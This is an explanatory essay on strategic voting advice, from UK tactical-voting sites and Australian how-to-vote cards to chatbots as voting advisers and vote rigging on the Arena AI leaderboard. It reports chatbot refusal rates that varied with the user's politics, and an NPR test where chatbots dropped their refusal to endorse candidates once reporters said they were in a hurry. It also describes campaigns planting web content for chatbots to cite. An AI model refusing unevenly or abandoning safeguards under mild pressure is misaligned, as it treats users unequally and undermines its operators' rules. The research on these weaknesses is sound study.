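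Advice did not decide who governed in 2024. By Best for Britain's own estimate, Labour would have won 62 fewer seats without any tactical voting, but the remaining 349 out of 650 would still have been a majority.

### Why accuracy is not influence

Tactical-voting sites publicise how often they were right. The Movement Forward, which ran StopTheTories.Vote, another 2024 site, reports in *2024 UK General Election Results* that the site was 99.67% accurate. The group counted two of the site's 609 recommendations as wrong, both in seats where a progressive candidate from a party other than the recommended one won. Best for Britain reports that it recommended the highest-placed progressive candidate in 99% of the 184 marginal seats where it advertised its advice.

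These figures measure forecasting, so a site with no visitors would have got the same score by making the same recommendations. A recommendation can also be correct without achieving the site's aim. In Kensington, GetVoting.org's final recommendation was Labour, which finished ahead of the Liberal Democrats, so the seat would count as a success by Best for Britain's measure even though the Conservatives won it.

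Influence can raise accuracy too. If enough people follow a recommendation, they can push the recommended party ahead of its rival and make a doubtful forecast come true. A high score could therefore come from a good model, from voters following its recommendations, or from many seats being easy to predict.

To estimate influence, one would need to know how many people voted differently because of the site. The Movement Forward gives the number of people who looked up its advice in some of the seats that the Conservatives lost, which at least shows how much influence would have been necessary. The last column assumes that the people who followed the advice would otherwise have voted for a third party or stayed at home:

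| Seat | People who looked up the advice | Winning margin | Share of them needed to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendon | just over 1,000 | 15 | about 1.6% |
| North East Hampshire | 5,300 | 634 | 12% |
| Mid Sussex | just over 10,000 | 6,662 | about 67% |

In Hendon, 16 people would have been enough to change the result. The Movement Forward is probably right that its advice did so, though other sites and Labour's own campaign could just as fairly claim the same. To change the result in Mid Sussex, two thirds of The Movement Forward's visitors would have had to change their votes, and many of them had presumably already decided or didn't live there.

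### How-to-vote cards in Australia

Australian voters elect the federal lower house by instant runoff and must number every candidate for the ballot to count. Many know little about the minor candidates, so a party's how-to-vote card, which shows the ranking the party wants, also saves them work. In 2022, for example, the Liberal card in the seat of Gilmore put the party's own candidate first, then three small right-wing parties, an independent, Labor and the Greens.

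The lower part of such a card often has no effect, because the counters never reach it. In Gilmore the last two candidates were the Labor member, who won, and the Liberal, so nobody counted the second choices of Liberal voters. A major party's order matters mainly in seats where it comes third. In other seats, the party can still offer a small party a higher place on its card in return for a higher place on the small party's card.

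Party leaders can also use how-to-vote cards to pursue quarrels with each other. In 2022 Pauline Hanson's right-wing One Nation party announced that it would place Labor above the Liberals in five seats held by moderates, after the Liberals had preferred another small party to One Nation in Tasmania. The seats included Bass, Goldstein, North Sydney and Sturt, none of which Labor won. Most One Nation voters prefer the Liberals to Labor, so the party was asking them to help punish the Liberals by risking a result many of them would have liked less.

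Fewer than 30% of voters now report using a how-to-vote card, and reliance on the cards has fallen since the 1960s. Preference flows between parties are higher than that, but they are a poor measure of how many voters follow the cards. In 2019, about 65% of preferences from One Nation and the United Australia Party went to the conservative Coalition, and about 82% of Greens voters ranked Labor above the Coalition, as their party usually recommends. Most of those Greens voters would surely have done so without a card.

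The effect of a how-to-vote card is easier to see when a party changes its advice. In the seat of Melbourne in 2010, the Liberal card placed the Greens above Labor. The Greens' Adam Bandt trailed Labor on first preferences but won after most of the Liberal candidate's ballots passed to him, so the card may well have decided the seat. In 2013 the Liberals put Labor above the Greens, but by then Bandt led on first preferences, and he won again despite the card.

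State rules differ. New South Wales lets voters number a single candidate, and many how-to-vote cards there recommend doing so. If that candidate is eliminated, the ballot has no further effect. South Australia displays all the parties' cards together in polling booths, which helps candidates who can't afford to send people to every booth. In Victoria, parties need the electoral commission's approval before they can hand out a card on election day.

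### Group voting tickets

A how-to-vote card works only if the voter copies it. From 1984 until 2016, a voter for the Australian Senate could instead mark one box for a party and adopt a complete ranking that the party had registered in advance. Well over nine in ten voters did this. Such a system makes following advice nearly automatic, since a voter has to make an effort to depart from the ticket.

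Each state elects several senators at once, and a candidate in an ordinary election needs about a seventh of the vote. Small parties with little in common agreed to rank each other high on their tickets. As the counters eliminated these parties one by one, their votes passed to whichever of them remained. In 2013, Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a seat in Victoria with 0.51% of first preferences. Without the tickets he would have had almost no chance, because few supporters of the other small parties would have ranked his party so high on their own.

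Parliament abolished the Senate tickets in 2016. The ballot now asks voters to number at least six parties, or at least 12 individual candidates. Parties still hand out how-to-vote cards, but each voter decides whether to copy one.

In a more extreme case, a Daylight Saving Party candidate won a seat in Western Australia's upper house in 2021 with 98 first-preference votes. The state abolished tickets later that year. Victoria still used them for its upper house in 2022.

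The tickets changed results more clearly than the British sites did because voters accepted the tickets' advice by default and all of a party's ballots moved together, though the advice was no more convincing than the sites' advice.

### The Hugo Award slates

Slates can also be powerful outside politics, especially when most voters spread their votes across many options. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the Hugo Award winners in two stages. In 2015, each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists, along with the option of giving no award, and the organisers counted these rankings by instant runoff.

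Two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published lists of what to nominate. They objected to what they saw as the awards' literary and political bias. Other members spread their nominations over a wide variety of works, so a fairly small group that agreed on what to nominate could take most of the finalist places. In five categories, all the finalists came from the lists.

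The advice worked at the first stage but failed at the second. Many members were angry about the lists and urged each other to rank "No Award" above the works on them, and "No Award" won all five of those categories. The only winner from the lists was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which was popular enough not to need them. The campaigns still changed the result, because other works lost their chance of an award.

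The convention's members approved a new nomination rule, E Pluribus Hugo, in 2015 and again in 2016, and the awards have used it since 2017. Each nominating ballot is worth one point, divided equally among the works on it that have not been eliminated. In every round, the counters compare the two works with the fewest points and eliminate the one on fewer ballots. They then divide the point from each ballot that listed the eliminated work among that ballot's remaining works, and repeat the process until six finalists are left.

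Suppose 200 of 1,000 members nominate the same slate of five works. The other 800 mostly choose obscure works, but five popular ones appear on 150, 145, 140, 135 and 130 of their ballots, and no ballot lists more than one of these five. Under the old rule, the slate would take all five places with 200 nominations each.

Under the new rule, the obscure works drop out first, and each popular work ends up with a full point from every ballot that listed it. The slate's 200 points are still divided equally among its five works. At 40 points each, these works now have the lowest totals, so they have to compete with each other. As they drop out (with ties settled by lot), the remaining ones rise to 50, 67 and then 100 points each, until one is left with 200. The six finalists are the five popular works and one from the slate.

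A group with a fifth of the voters can therefore still get a finalist, which seems fair, but it no longer gains by recommending five works to everybody. The rule applies in the same way whether people who nominated the same works followed advice or simply had the same taste.

### Coached answers to a student survey

Advice can also come from the institution that voters are supposed to judge. Final-year students in the United Kingdom fill in the National Student Survey, and newspapers use its results in their university rankings. In 2008, a recording revealed staff in Kingston University's psychology department telling students to give more favourable answers than they otherwise might. The staff argued that employers would think less of a Kingston degree if the university came near the bottom.

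This was strategic advice in the strict sense, because the students could benefit from a better ranking and the staff weren't trying to convince them that the teaching was good. The benefit depended on other universities not doing the same, since the order wouldn't change if every department's students added a point to their answers.

The recording proves that staff gave the advice, but it doesn't show how many students followed it. The body that funded English universities removed the department's results from that year's survey, so the department received no score regardless of how students answered.

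## Chatbots as voting advisers

British tactical-voting sites publish one recommendation for each constituency, which voters have to look up. A chatbot answers each user privately, and many people already have one on their phones for other reasons. It can match the user's opinions to a party, argue for a party, or recommend a vote based on how that vote would affect the result.

### How many people ask

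Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote and one in seven were open to doing so, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). The share who had used one is close to the 6% who used any tactical-voting site in 2019. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues surveyed 1,220 people before the October 2025 parliamentary election, and 10% said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, parties or election issues. The share was 17% among people aged 18 to 34 and 6% among those aged 55 or over.

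American surveys have asked broader questions and found higher figures. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship they had used AI to look up election information. Political scientist Andrew Hall's essay *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, published by Free Systems, cites a survey in which one in five respondents asked ChatGPT about politics. Someone who looks up a registration deadline isn't asking how to vote, so the share who take voting advice from a chatbot is probably lower than either figure.

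Questionnaire-based voting advice applications still reach more people in some countries. More than half of voters used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, according to Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*

### One adviser for many similar voters

Suppose 2,500 people want to keep the same candidate out and must choose between two allied candidates who could do it. If each person tosses a coin, the two allies typically end up about 50 votes apart. If everyone follows a chatbot that always gives the same answer, the gap is 2,500 votes. A chatbot can produce a block of votes like this without anyone organising it or intending it, whereas Australian parties had to register their Senate tickets and the Hugo campaigners had to publish lists.

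Such a block can help its members. Opponents of the Conservatives in Kensington lost in 2019 because they didn't agree on a candidate, and a shared adviser might have helped them settle on one.

A chatbot's advice can also backfire when too many voters follow it. In the 23-voter Borda election, the advice to bury C works if two or three voters take it but backfires if all nine do. Tailored ballots would avoid this, but a chatbot that handles each conversation separately has no information about how many other people have asked.

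A block of voters forms only if the chatbot gives similar voters the same answer and enough of them follow it. Researchers have measured both conditions, though mostly for advice about which party fits a voter's opinions.

### Five models and the Japanese Communist Party

The clearest case of identical advice comes from Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models in the last week of the campaign. Two models were from OpenAI, one was from Google, and two were versions of xAI's Grok, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web. Each profile gave a gender, a region and whether the voter lived in a city or the countryside. Most also gave an opinion on the issue that mattered most to the voter. For each profile, the researchers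 asked the model to search for current information and choose one of 11 parties.

When a profile contained no opinion, the models recommended the Communists at most 7% of the time. Adding a single left-leaning opinion often changed this completely. The table gives the change in the Communists' share of recommendations, in percentage points, for four of the 12 issues:

| Opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok, web only | Grok, web and X |
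|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Replace nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 | +67 |
| End the sales tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |

The last row shows that the pattern didn't hold for every left-leaning opinion. Where it did hold, it was very strong, and it appeared again in March with four more powerful models, including one from Anthropic. Two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, were just as far to the left on several of these issues. A voter who opposed changing the constitution therefore had at least three reasonable choices, but Grok nearly always named the same one.

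Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to what the models could read. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper, Akahata, is open to everyone, while major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies' crawlers. The party's site was the second or third most cited for four of the five models. Akahata looks much like any other newspaper online, and when Miyazaki and Hall asked models to sort web pages into journalism and public relations, the models often classified party pages as journalism.

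This is probably part of the explanation, but some of the results don't fit it well. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, while GPT-5 Mini cited party websites most often. Yet on the constitution, Grok recommended the Communists more reliably than GPT-5 Mini did. Letting Grok search X made X its most cited site but changed no party's share of recommendations by more than two percentage points. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that the citations don't explain the differences between models, and they leave separating the effects of training and search to later work.

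The prompt may also have contributed, because it required an answer naming exactly one party. When several parties fitted equally well, a slight preference from any cause could decide almost every answer, whereas a thousand friends giving advice would break the same tie in different ways.

Refusals also depended on the voter's opinions. GPT-5 Mini declined to choose a party for 21% of profiles with right-leaning opinions and 16% of those with left-leaning opinions. It declined for 38% of profiles of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers.

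### Matching errors in Germany and the Netherlands

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views on taxes, immigration and climate change of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election, along with how much each person cared about each issue. They then compared its recommendations with those of a simple formula. The formula adds up the distances between voter and party on the three issues, weighted by how much the voter cares about each, and picks the party with the smallest total. The party positions came from a survey of experts.

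Gemini and the formula agreed for 68% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula recommended it to 19% and only 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, so in these cases Gemini usually chose a different party from the formula's but on the same side of politics.

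The formula is an imperfect standard because its three issues leave out most of what people vote on. But both methods used the same information about the voters, so the difference must come from what Gemini had learned about the parties or from how it weighed the issues. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data because it gets heavy coverage. They also gave Gemini files of 20 voters at a time, which is not how people ask a chatbot for advice.

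The Dutch data protection authority found a larger distortion in 2025. De León and colleagues report that chatbots named either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA as the best match in more than 56% of the authority's tests, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The chatbots had 15 parties to choose from, but they hardly ever put several of the others first, even when the voter's opinions matched those parties' positions perfectly.

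The favoured party was on the far left in Japan, on the far right in Germany and towards either end of the political spectrum in the Netherlands. The chatbots seem to treat voters as more extreme than they are, rather than having a fixed political bias. However, Gemini tended to recommend the more moderate Social Democrats to Die Linke's natural voters, which doesn't fit this explanation.

### Little attention to strategy

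None of these tests could have detected good strategic advice. Miyazaki and Hall chose the proportional-representation part of the Japanese election so that tactical considerations wouldn't complicate the results. Atkinson and Saproza counted a recommendation as good if the party was close to the voter's views, whatever its electoral chances.

Before Hungary's April 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) came closer to testing strategic advice. Its *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) used five sets of opinions, each exactly matching one party's positions. Researchers gave each set to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and asked either whom to vote for or what percentage of the user's views matched each party. They repeated every prompt ten times, for 200 answers in all.

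One voter profile matched Tisza, the main challenger to the governing party, Fidesz. When asked whom this voter should support, ChatGPT never recommended Tisza. In half of its answers, the closest match was the Democratic Coalition, a small party that consistently polled below the 5% needed to enter parliament. A voter who followed this advice in order to change the government would probably have wasted their vote. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that the answers gave almost no attention to strategic voting, local contests or possible coalitions.

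Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, so the advice can't have hurt it much. Outdated information may explain many of the errors, because all of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile also discussed parties that weren't running. The answers were also inconsistent. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the Socialists at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. Such inconsistency makes the advice worse, but it also makes it less likely that many voters will cast identical ballots.

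AI companies train chatbots not to endorse candidates, which may be another reason strategy rarely comes up. Users can easily get round this training. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots that all declined at first to recommend candidates for races in New York. When reporters added that they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini produced a list to suit the voter's politics within two or three prompts.

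Some voters ask chatbots for strategic advice and get it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

This may not have been the right answer. To keep Pratt out of the top two, both Bass and Raman had to finish ahead of him, so Taylor's vote would help most if it went to whichever of them was more likely to come third. If that was Raman, a chatbot that persuaded many voters like Taylor to choose Bass could have put Pratt in the top two. In the end, Bass and Raman both advanced.

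Strategic advice also depends on knowing which race the voter can vote in, and chatbots often fail to identify a voter's congressional district. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan report that 48% of the guides didn't say which congressional district the address was in, and that 22% of the rest named the wrong one.

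The adviser also has to know who is likely to win. NPR reports that when researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots who was ahead in various races, all seven commonly cited betting markets such as Polymarket. Market prices can be good forecasts, but a person with enough money can move them, at least for a while. A chatbot that based tactical advice on manipulated prices would pass the false forecast on to its users.

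Far less is known about how well chatbots give real voters tactical advice than about what they can work out in small elections with known ballots. Almost all the research on chatbots and voters concerns persuasion or matching people with candidates and parties.

### How much the advice changes votes

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments published in December 2025 in which researchers instructed chatbots to promote a candidate. More than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris out of 100 before the 2024 election, then talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Those whose chatbot promoted the candidate they opposed moved a few points towards that candidate, and some of the effect remained a month later. Few changed how they planned to vote. The same experiment had a larger effect on 1,530 Canadians and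 2,118 Poles in 2025.

Germann and colleagues studied a more ordinary kind of advice. Before the 2024 UK election, they required half of 3,350 survey participants to complete a 25-question voting advice application. The other half answered the same questions but didn't see which party matched them best, so the researchers could compare people who received a recommendation with people who would have received the same one.

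| Experiment | What it measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot, US | Harris voters' support for Trump, out of 100 | almost +4 points |
| Persuasive chatbot, US | Trump voters' support for Harris, out of 100 | +2.3 points |
| Persuasive chatbot, Canada and Poland | Opinion of the less favoured candidate | about +10 points |
| Voting advice application, UK | Intention to vote for the top match, immediately afterwards | +3.7 percentage points |
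| Voting advice application, UK | Actual votes for the top match | +1.6 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Voting advice application, UK | Actual votes for the top match, undecided voters only | +6.7 percentage points |

The chatbots' effects look larger, but a voter can rate an opposing candidate ten points higher and still vote the same way. The last two rows are the most useful for judging whether advice changes results, and their figures are similar to the 2 to 6 points that Frese and colleagues found for a first-place recommendation in the European elections. Chatbot advice may work better or worse than a questionnaire's. Miyazaki and Hall cite a December 2025 study by Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi in which chatbots that served as voting advice applications informed young unaligned voters but seldom swayed them.

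Tactical voting reduced the effect of the advice in Britain. About 14% of participants said they had voted tactically. When Germann and colleagues replaced these votes with the parties the voters preferred, the effect rose from 1.6 points to 3 and was no longer likely to be due to chance. The application had changed which party some people preferred, but they voted for one that could win. A chatbot that also discussed the local race could influence both the preference and the tactical decision.

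In a constituency with 50,000 voters, 5% of them, or 2,500 people, might ask a chatbot how to vote. If it recommended the same party to all of them and was as effective as the British application, by these figures the party would gain roughly 40 to 170 votes. That would have been enough to change the result in Hendon in 2024, where the margin was 15 votes, and perhaps in Kensington in 2019, where it was 150, but in few other places. The real gain would be smaller, since the 2,500 would have different opinions and so get different recommendations. It would be larger if more people asked or if people trusted chatbots more than questionnaires.

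### Supplying the adviser's sources

People outside the company that runs a chatbot can influence its advice by publishing web pages for it to find, because chatbots now search the web before they answer. NPR reports that campaigns have started doing this, and the Inquirer's article mentions strategists who put more material online in formats that chatbots seem more likely to use, such as bullet points.

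Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that, in the same Washington Post tests, Microsoft's Copilot cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 75% of its answers, and ChatGPT cited it in 22%. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, built the site with AI agents that collected information on thousands of candidates, and intended it for chatbots as well as people. By his count, Microsoft's systems referred to it more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

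The site's mistakes reached voters through chatbots. Copilot repeated its claim that Senator Jon Husted had supported a bill that passed before he took office. ChatGPT repeated an error from another small site, which put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district.

These look like honest errors, and Duncan and Schaul don't accuse Ezrick of favouring anybody. They counted citations but didn't measure whether recommendations changed, and a chatbot may cite a page without relying on it much. But somebody with a favourite candidate could use the same method. One page could reach users of several chatbots, so voters who compared two might not notice anything wrong.

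A forecast would be the most useful thing to supply for strategic advice. Chatbots in the tests also regularly cited Smarter.Vote, a small site produced mostly by AI that tries to predict who will win. Its founder says AI bots have cited it 1.7 million times, far more than the number of people who have visited it. Like the false polls that Mousseau and colleagues studied, a false forecast on the site could persuade voters to abandon a candidate who could have won.

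Such influence can be short-lived. After the Post told OpenAI about its results, ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell to 4% in a second round of tests. But over the same period, Claude, which had mainly cited established nonprofit guides, began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently. Ballotpedia, a long-established guide with a staff of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT through faulty security settings, which made it easier for newer sites to take its place.

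### What voters gain

Without a chatbot, many voters would know less. California's 2026 race for governor had 61 candidates. The Inquirer's article describes a Democrat, Robert Siebelink, who used Claude to narrow the field to two, asked it how to vote strategically, and filled in his whole ballot in under half an hour. A voter in Baltimore spent an hour on research that had taken him about 20 hours the last time. He checked some of the chatbot's links, which not all voters will do.

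Chatbots may most benefit the people whom voting advice applications tend not to reach. Users of those applications tend to be young, educated and already interested in politics. For just over half of voters in the German study, Gemini recommended a party closer to their opinions than the one they had chosen, and for about 12% it recommended one further away. The average improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. These are potential gains, which Atkinson and Saproza calculated as if everyone had followed the advice.

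Erikson argues that this kind of access is worth protecting, because a chatbot can answer almost any question at the user's level without judging them. The argument applies at least as well to strategic advice. Many British voters who have a reason to vote tactically don't. Some surely prefer to vote sincerely, but others may not know which candidates can win in their constituency. Party activists and people who follow the polls closely already know this, and a chatbot with reliable local information could tell everybody else for almost nothing.

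Hall thinks a good adviser should accept the user's values as stated but check whether the candidates' records support their promises. A strategic adviser would also have to ask which results the voter most wants to avoid. Claude had this information only because Taylor had told it she wanted to stop Pratt.

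## Crowd votes that rank AI models

On the website Arena, anyone can type in a request, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, and it turns the votes into a public ranking. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. By June 2026 it had collected more than 10 million votes, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

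An adviser could ask people to vote for a favourite model on Arena, but voters would have trouble following the advice because they can't choose which two models they compare and aren't supposed to know which is which. One part of the adviser's task is easier than in an election, because Arena publishes the standings while voting continues and the adviser doesn't need a poll.

### From votes to scores

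Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If models A and B have scores θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A model that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance.

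Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, describe how Arena finds the scores. It picks the ones that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Suppose the current scores give a model a probability *p* of winning some match. If it won, raising its score slightly increases the logarithm of the total probability at a rate of 1 − *p*. If it lost, raising its score reduces the logarithm at a rate of *p*. At the best scores these increases and decreases cancel out, so for every model:

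number of wins = sum of its predicted probabilities of winning, over all its matches

The fitted scores therefore give each model as many expected wins as it actually had, counting a tie as half a win. Arena shows some models to voters more often than others, and its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, explains that Arena reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. The equality then holds for weighted wins.

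Only differences between scores matter, so Arena can display them on any convenient scale. On the scale it uses, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of beating it.

### Votes on other pairs

Suppose A and B have each met a third model, C, 100 times and have never met each other. A won 60 of its matches and B won 59. With so few models, the fitting condition is easy to satisfy: A's predicted chance of beating C must be 60%, and B's must be 59%. A is then 70 points ahead of C, and B is 63 points ahead of C. A few more votes can reverse the order:

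| Votes added | A's wins against C | B's wins against C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 59 of 100 (59.0%) | A |
| Two wins for B over C | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 61 of 102 (59.8%) | A |
| Three wins for B over C | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 62 of 103 (60.2%) | B |
| One win for C over A | 60 of 101 (59.4%) | 59 of 100 (59.0%) | A |
| Two wins for C over A | 60 of 102 (58.8%) | 59 of 100 (59.0%) | B |

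B does not play in the matches in the last two rows, yet two of them are enough to put it first. These matches also help B more than its own wins do, because an unlikely result moves the scores more than a likely one. B already had a 59% chance of beating C, so another win puts it only 0.41 of a win above expectation. A had a 60% chance of winning, so another loss puts it 0.6 of a win below expectation.

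A supporter of B can therefore help B by voting against A, much as the BCA voters in the Borda election could help B by burying C. A vote between two other models can also help B. Suppose instead that A has won 60 of 100 matches against C, B has won 59 of 100 against a fourth model, D, and C and D have each won 50 of their 100 matches against each other. A is again slightly ahead of B. If D beats C three more times, D's score rises relative to C's, and B's score rises with it, moving B into first place.

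A's initial lead meant very little. In the first example, it was about 7 points with a standard error of about 50, so another hundred honest votes on each pair could easily have put B ahead.

### Simulated campaigns

Two teams have estimated how many false votes it would take to move a model up Arena's ranking. Each team added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, which left the public ranking unchanged.

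*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates a participant who votes for one favoured model whenever it appears and otherwise doesn't vote. It assumes the participant recognises the model with 95% accuracy. Google and university researchers wrote the paper with help from Arena's developers.

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Extra votes needed | Comparisons needed |
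|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is so much larger because most comparisons don't include the favoured model. When pairs are drawn at random from 129 models, it appears in about one comparison in 65.

For a campaign of volunteers, the number of comparisons matters more than the number of votes. Ten comparisons each by 4,500 people would have been enough to move the second-placed model into first, provided they could recognise its answers as reliably as the simulated participant. Most people probably couldn't, since Arena's voters see only two unlabelled answers, whereas party supporters who want to follow advice can find the party's name on the ballot.

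Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated a campaign that also votes when the favoured model is absent. In each of those comparisons it picks whichever result would most help the favourite, usually by hurting a model just above it. Their main simulations added 20,000 votes, or about 1.2% of the total, for models that started at around 92nd place:

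| Simulated campaign | Places gained |
|---|---|
| Votes only for the favoured model | about 4 |
| Votes on every pair | about 10 |
| Votes on every pair, but can identify the models in only half of them | 4 to 6 |
| Votes on every pair, but the favoured model never appears | 5 or 6 |

(Except in the third row, the campaign always knows which models it is comparing.)

The last row confirms on real data what the small example suggested, but each vote on a pair that doesn't include the favoured model has very little effect. The favoured model appears in about 310 of 20,000 random comparisons. Those 310 votes raised it about four places, while the other 19,700 raised it only about six more. Two losses mattered a lot in the small example because A had met only one opponent, whereas each model on Arena has thousands of votes against many opponents.

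Some gains were larger. Microsoft's Phi-3-small model rose 15 places after about 27,000 false votes, while the same number of ordinary votes raised it by one. Still, rising 10 or 15 places in the lower half of the table matters much less to a company than rising one place at the top.

Such a campaign would also be hard to run with human followers. An instruction to vote for one model is simple, but voting on every pair requires a separate instruction for each of the thousands of possible pairs, and the best instruction can change as the scores change. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what one person could do with software than of what a crowd could do by following advice.

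Min and colleagues then tested several countermeasures. Suspending accounts that kept giving the same response removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. A test for accounts whose voting differed from the usual pattern caught some strategies and missed others. Discarding any vote for a model whose opponent would normally win more than 70% of the time reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. But this also discards honest votes for the weaker model, which makes strong models look stronger than they are.

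Ordinary voters gave little protection even when they outnumbered the campaign. Adding 100,000 genuine new votes to the simulation typically reduced the campaign's gain by only about one place.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked whether *removing* a few votes would change which model ranked first. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and recalculates all the scores. The recalculation is exact, so any change it finds is real, but the method could miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the leader.

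In a set of 57,477 votes from Arena, removing two was enough. GPT-4-0125-preview had been first and GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version from OpenAI, second. The two votes were defeats of the second-placed model by models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it came first. Other rankings were less sensitive:

| Ranking | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
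| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, votes by an AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena's ranking for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was so much more robust because its 80 questions are carefully written and its judges are experts. But it also includes only six models, and the best two of six are likely to be further apart than the best two of a much larger group, which may explain some of the robustness. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be sensitive even when it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

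Two people could not necessarily have changed the leader by voting, because adding new votes is different from removing chosen ones. Someone removing votes can search the whole record for the most unusual results, but a voter has to take whichever pair comes up.

Finding and recognising the favoured model is a bigger obstacle for a strategic voter than the number of votes needed. Suppose the second-placed model had an 80% chance of beating each of the two weak models that it lost to. Removing both losses would improve its record by 1.6 wins relative to expectation. A new win against an equal opponent improves it by half a win, so about four such wins would have the same effect. With 129 models, however, a voter would need about 260 comparisons to see the favoured model four times, and would have to recognise it each time.

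The result also wouldn't last, because ordinary voting would soon reverse the order again, perhaps several times. In 1,000 matches between equal models, each model's number of wins commonly varies by about 16 in either direction, which is much larger than a lead that disappears with two votes. The finding is therefore better evidence of how close the two models were than of how easily somebody could take over the ranking. In the simulation with 1.7 million votes, closing the gap between first and second took nearly 700 votes.

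In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, one of the researchers, says that if first place depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume that the leader will consistently do better in use.

### Arena's safeguards

Arena already had some protections before these results appeared, including limits on voting speed and checks for bots and malicious users. It began adding logins and more bot tests while working with the researchers who simulated the 696-vote campaign. The researchers estimated that a campaign might cost only about $440 without any safeguards. Logins and voting limits raise the cost because one person needs many accounts. For example, if each account could make 100 comparisons, a campaign of 45,000 comparisons would need 450 accounts.

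These measures are much less useful against strategic advice. If 450 real people each made 100 comparisons from their own accounts, they would stay within the same limit. Hiding the models' names protects better, because it makes the advice hard to follow. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filters for repeated prompts and for conversations that give away a model's identity, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

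Arena's policy also requires at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before a model joins the ranking. A score based on so few votes is still easy to change. If a model has won half of 1,000 matches against equal opponents, 50 extra wins raise its score by about 17 points. The same 50 wins would add less than one point for a model with 20,000 votes. New models also attract the most attention, so a campaign could have its largest effect when people are most likely to look.

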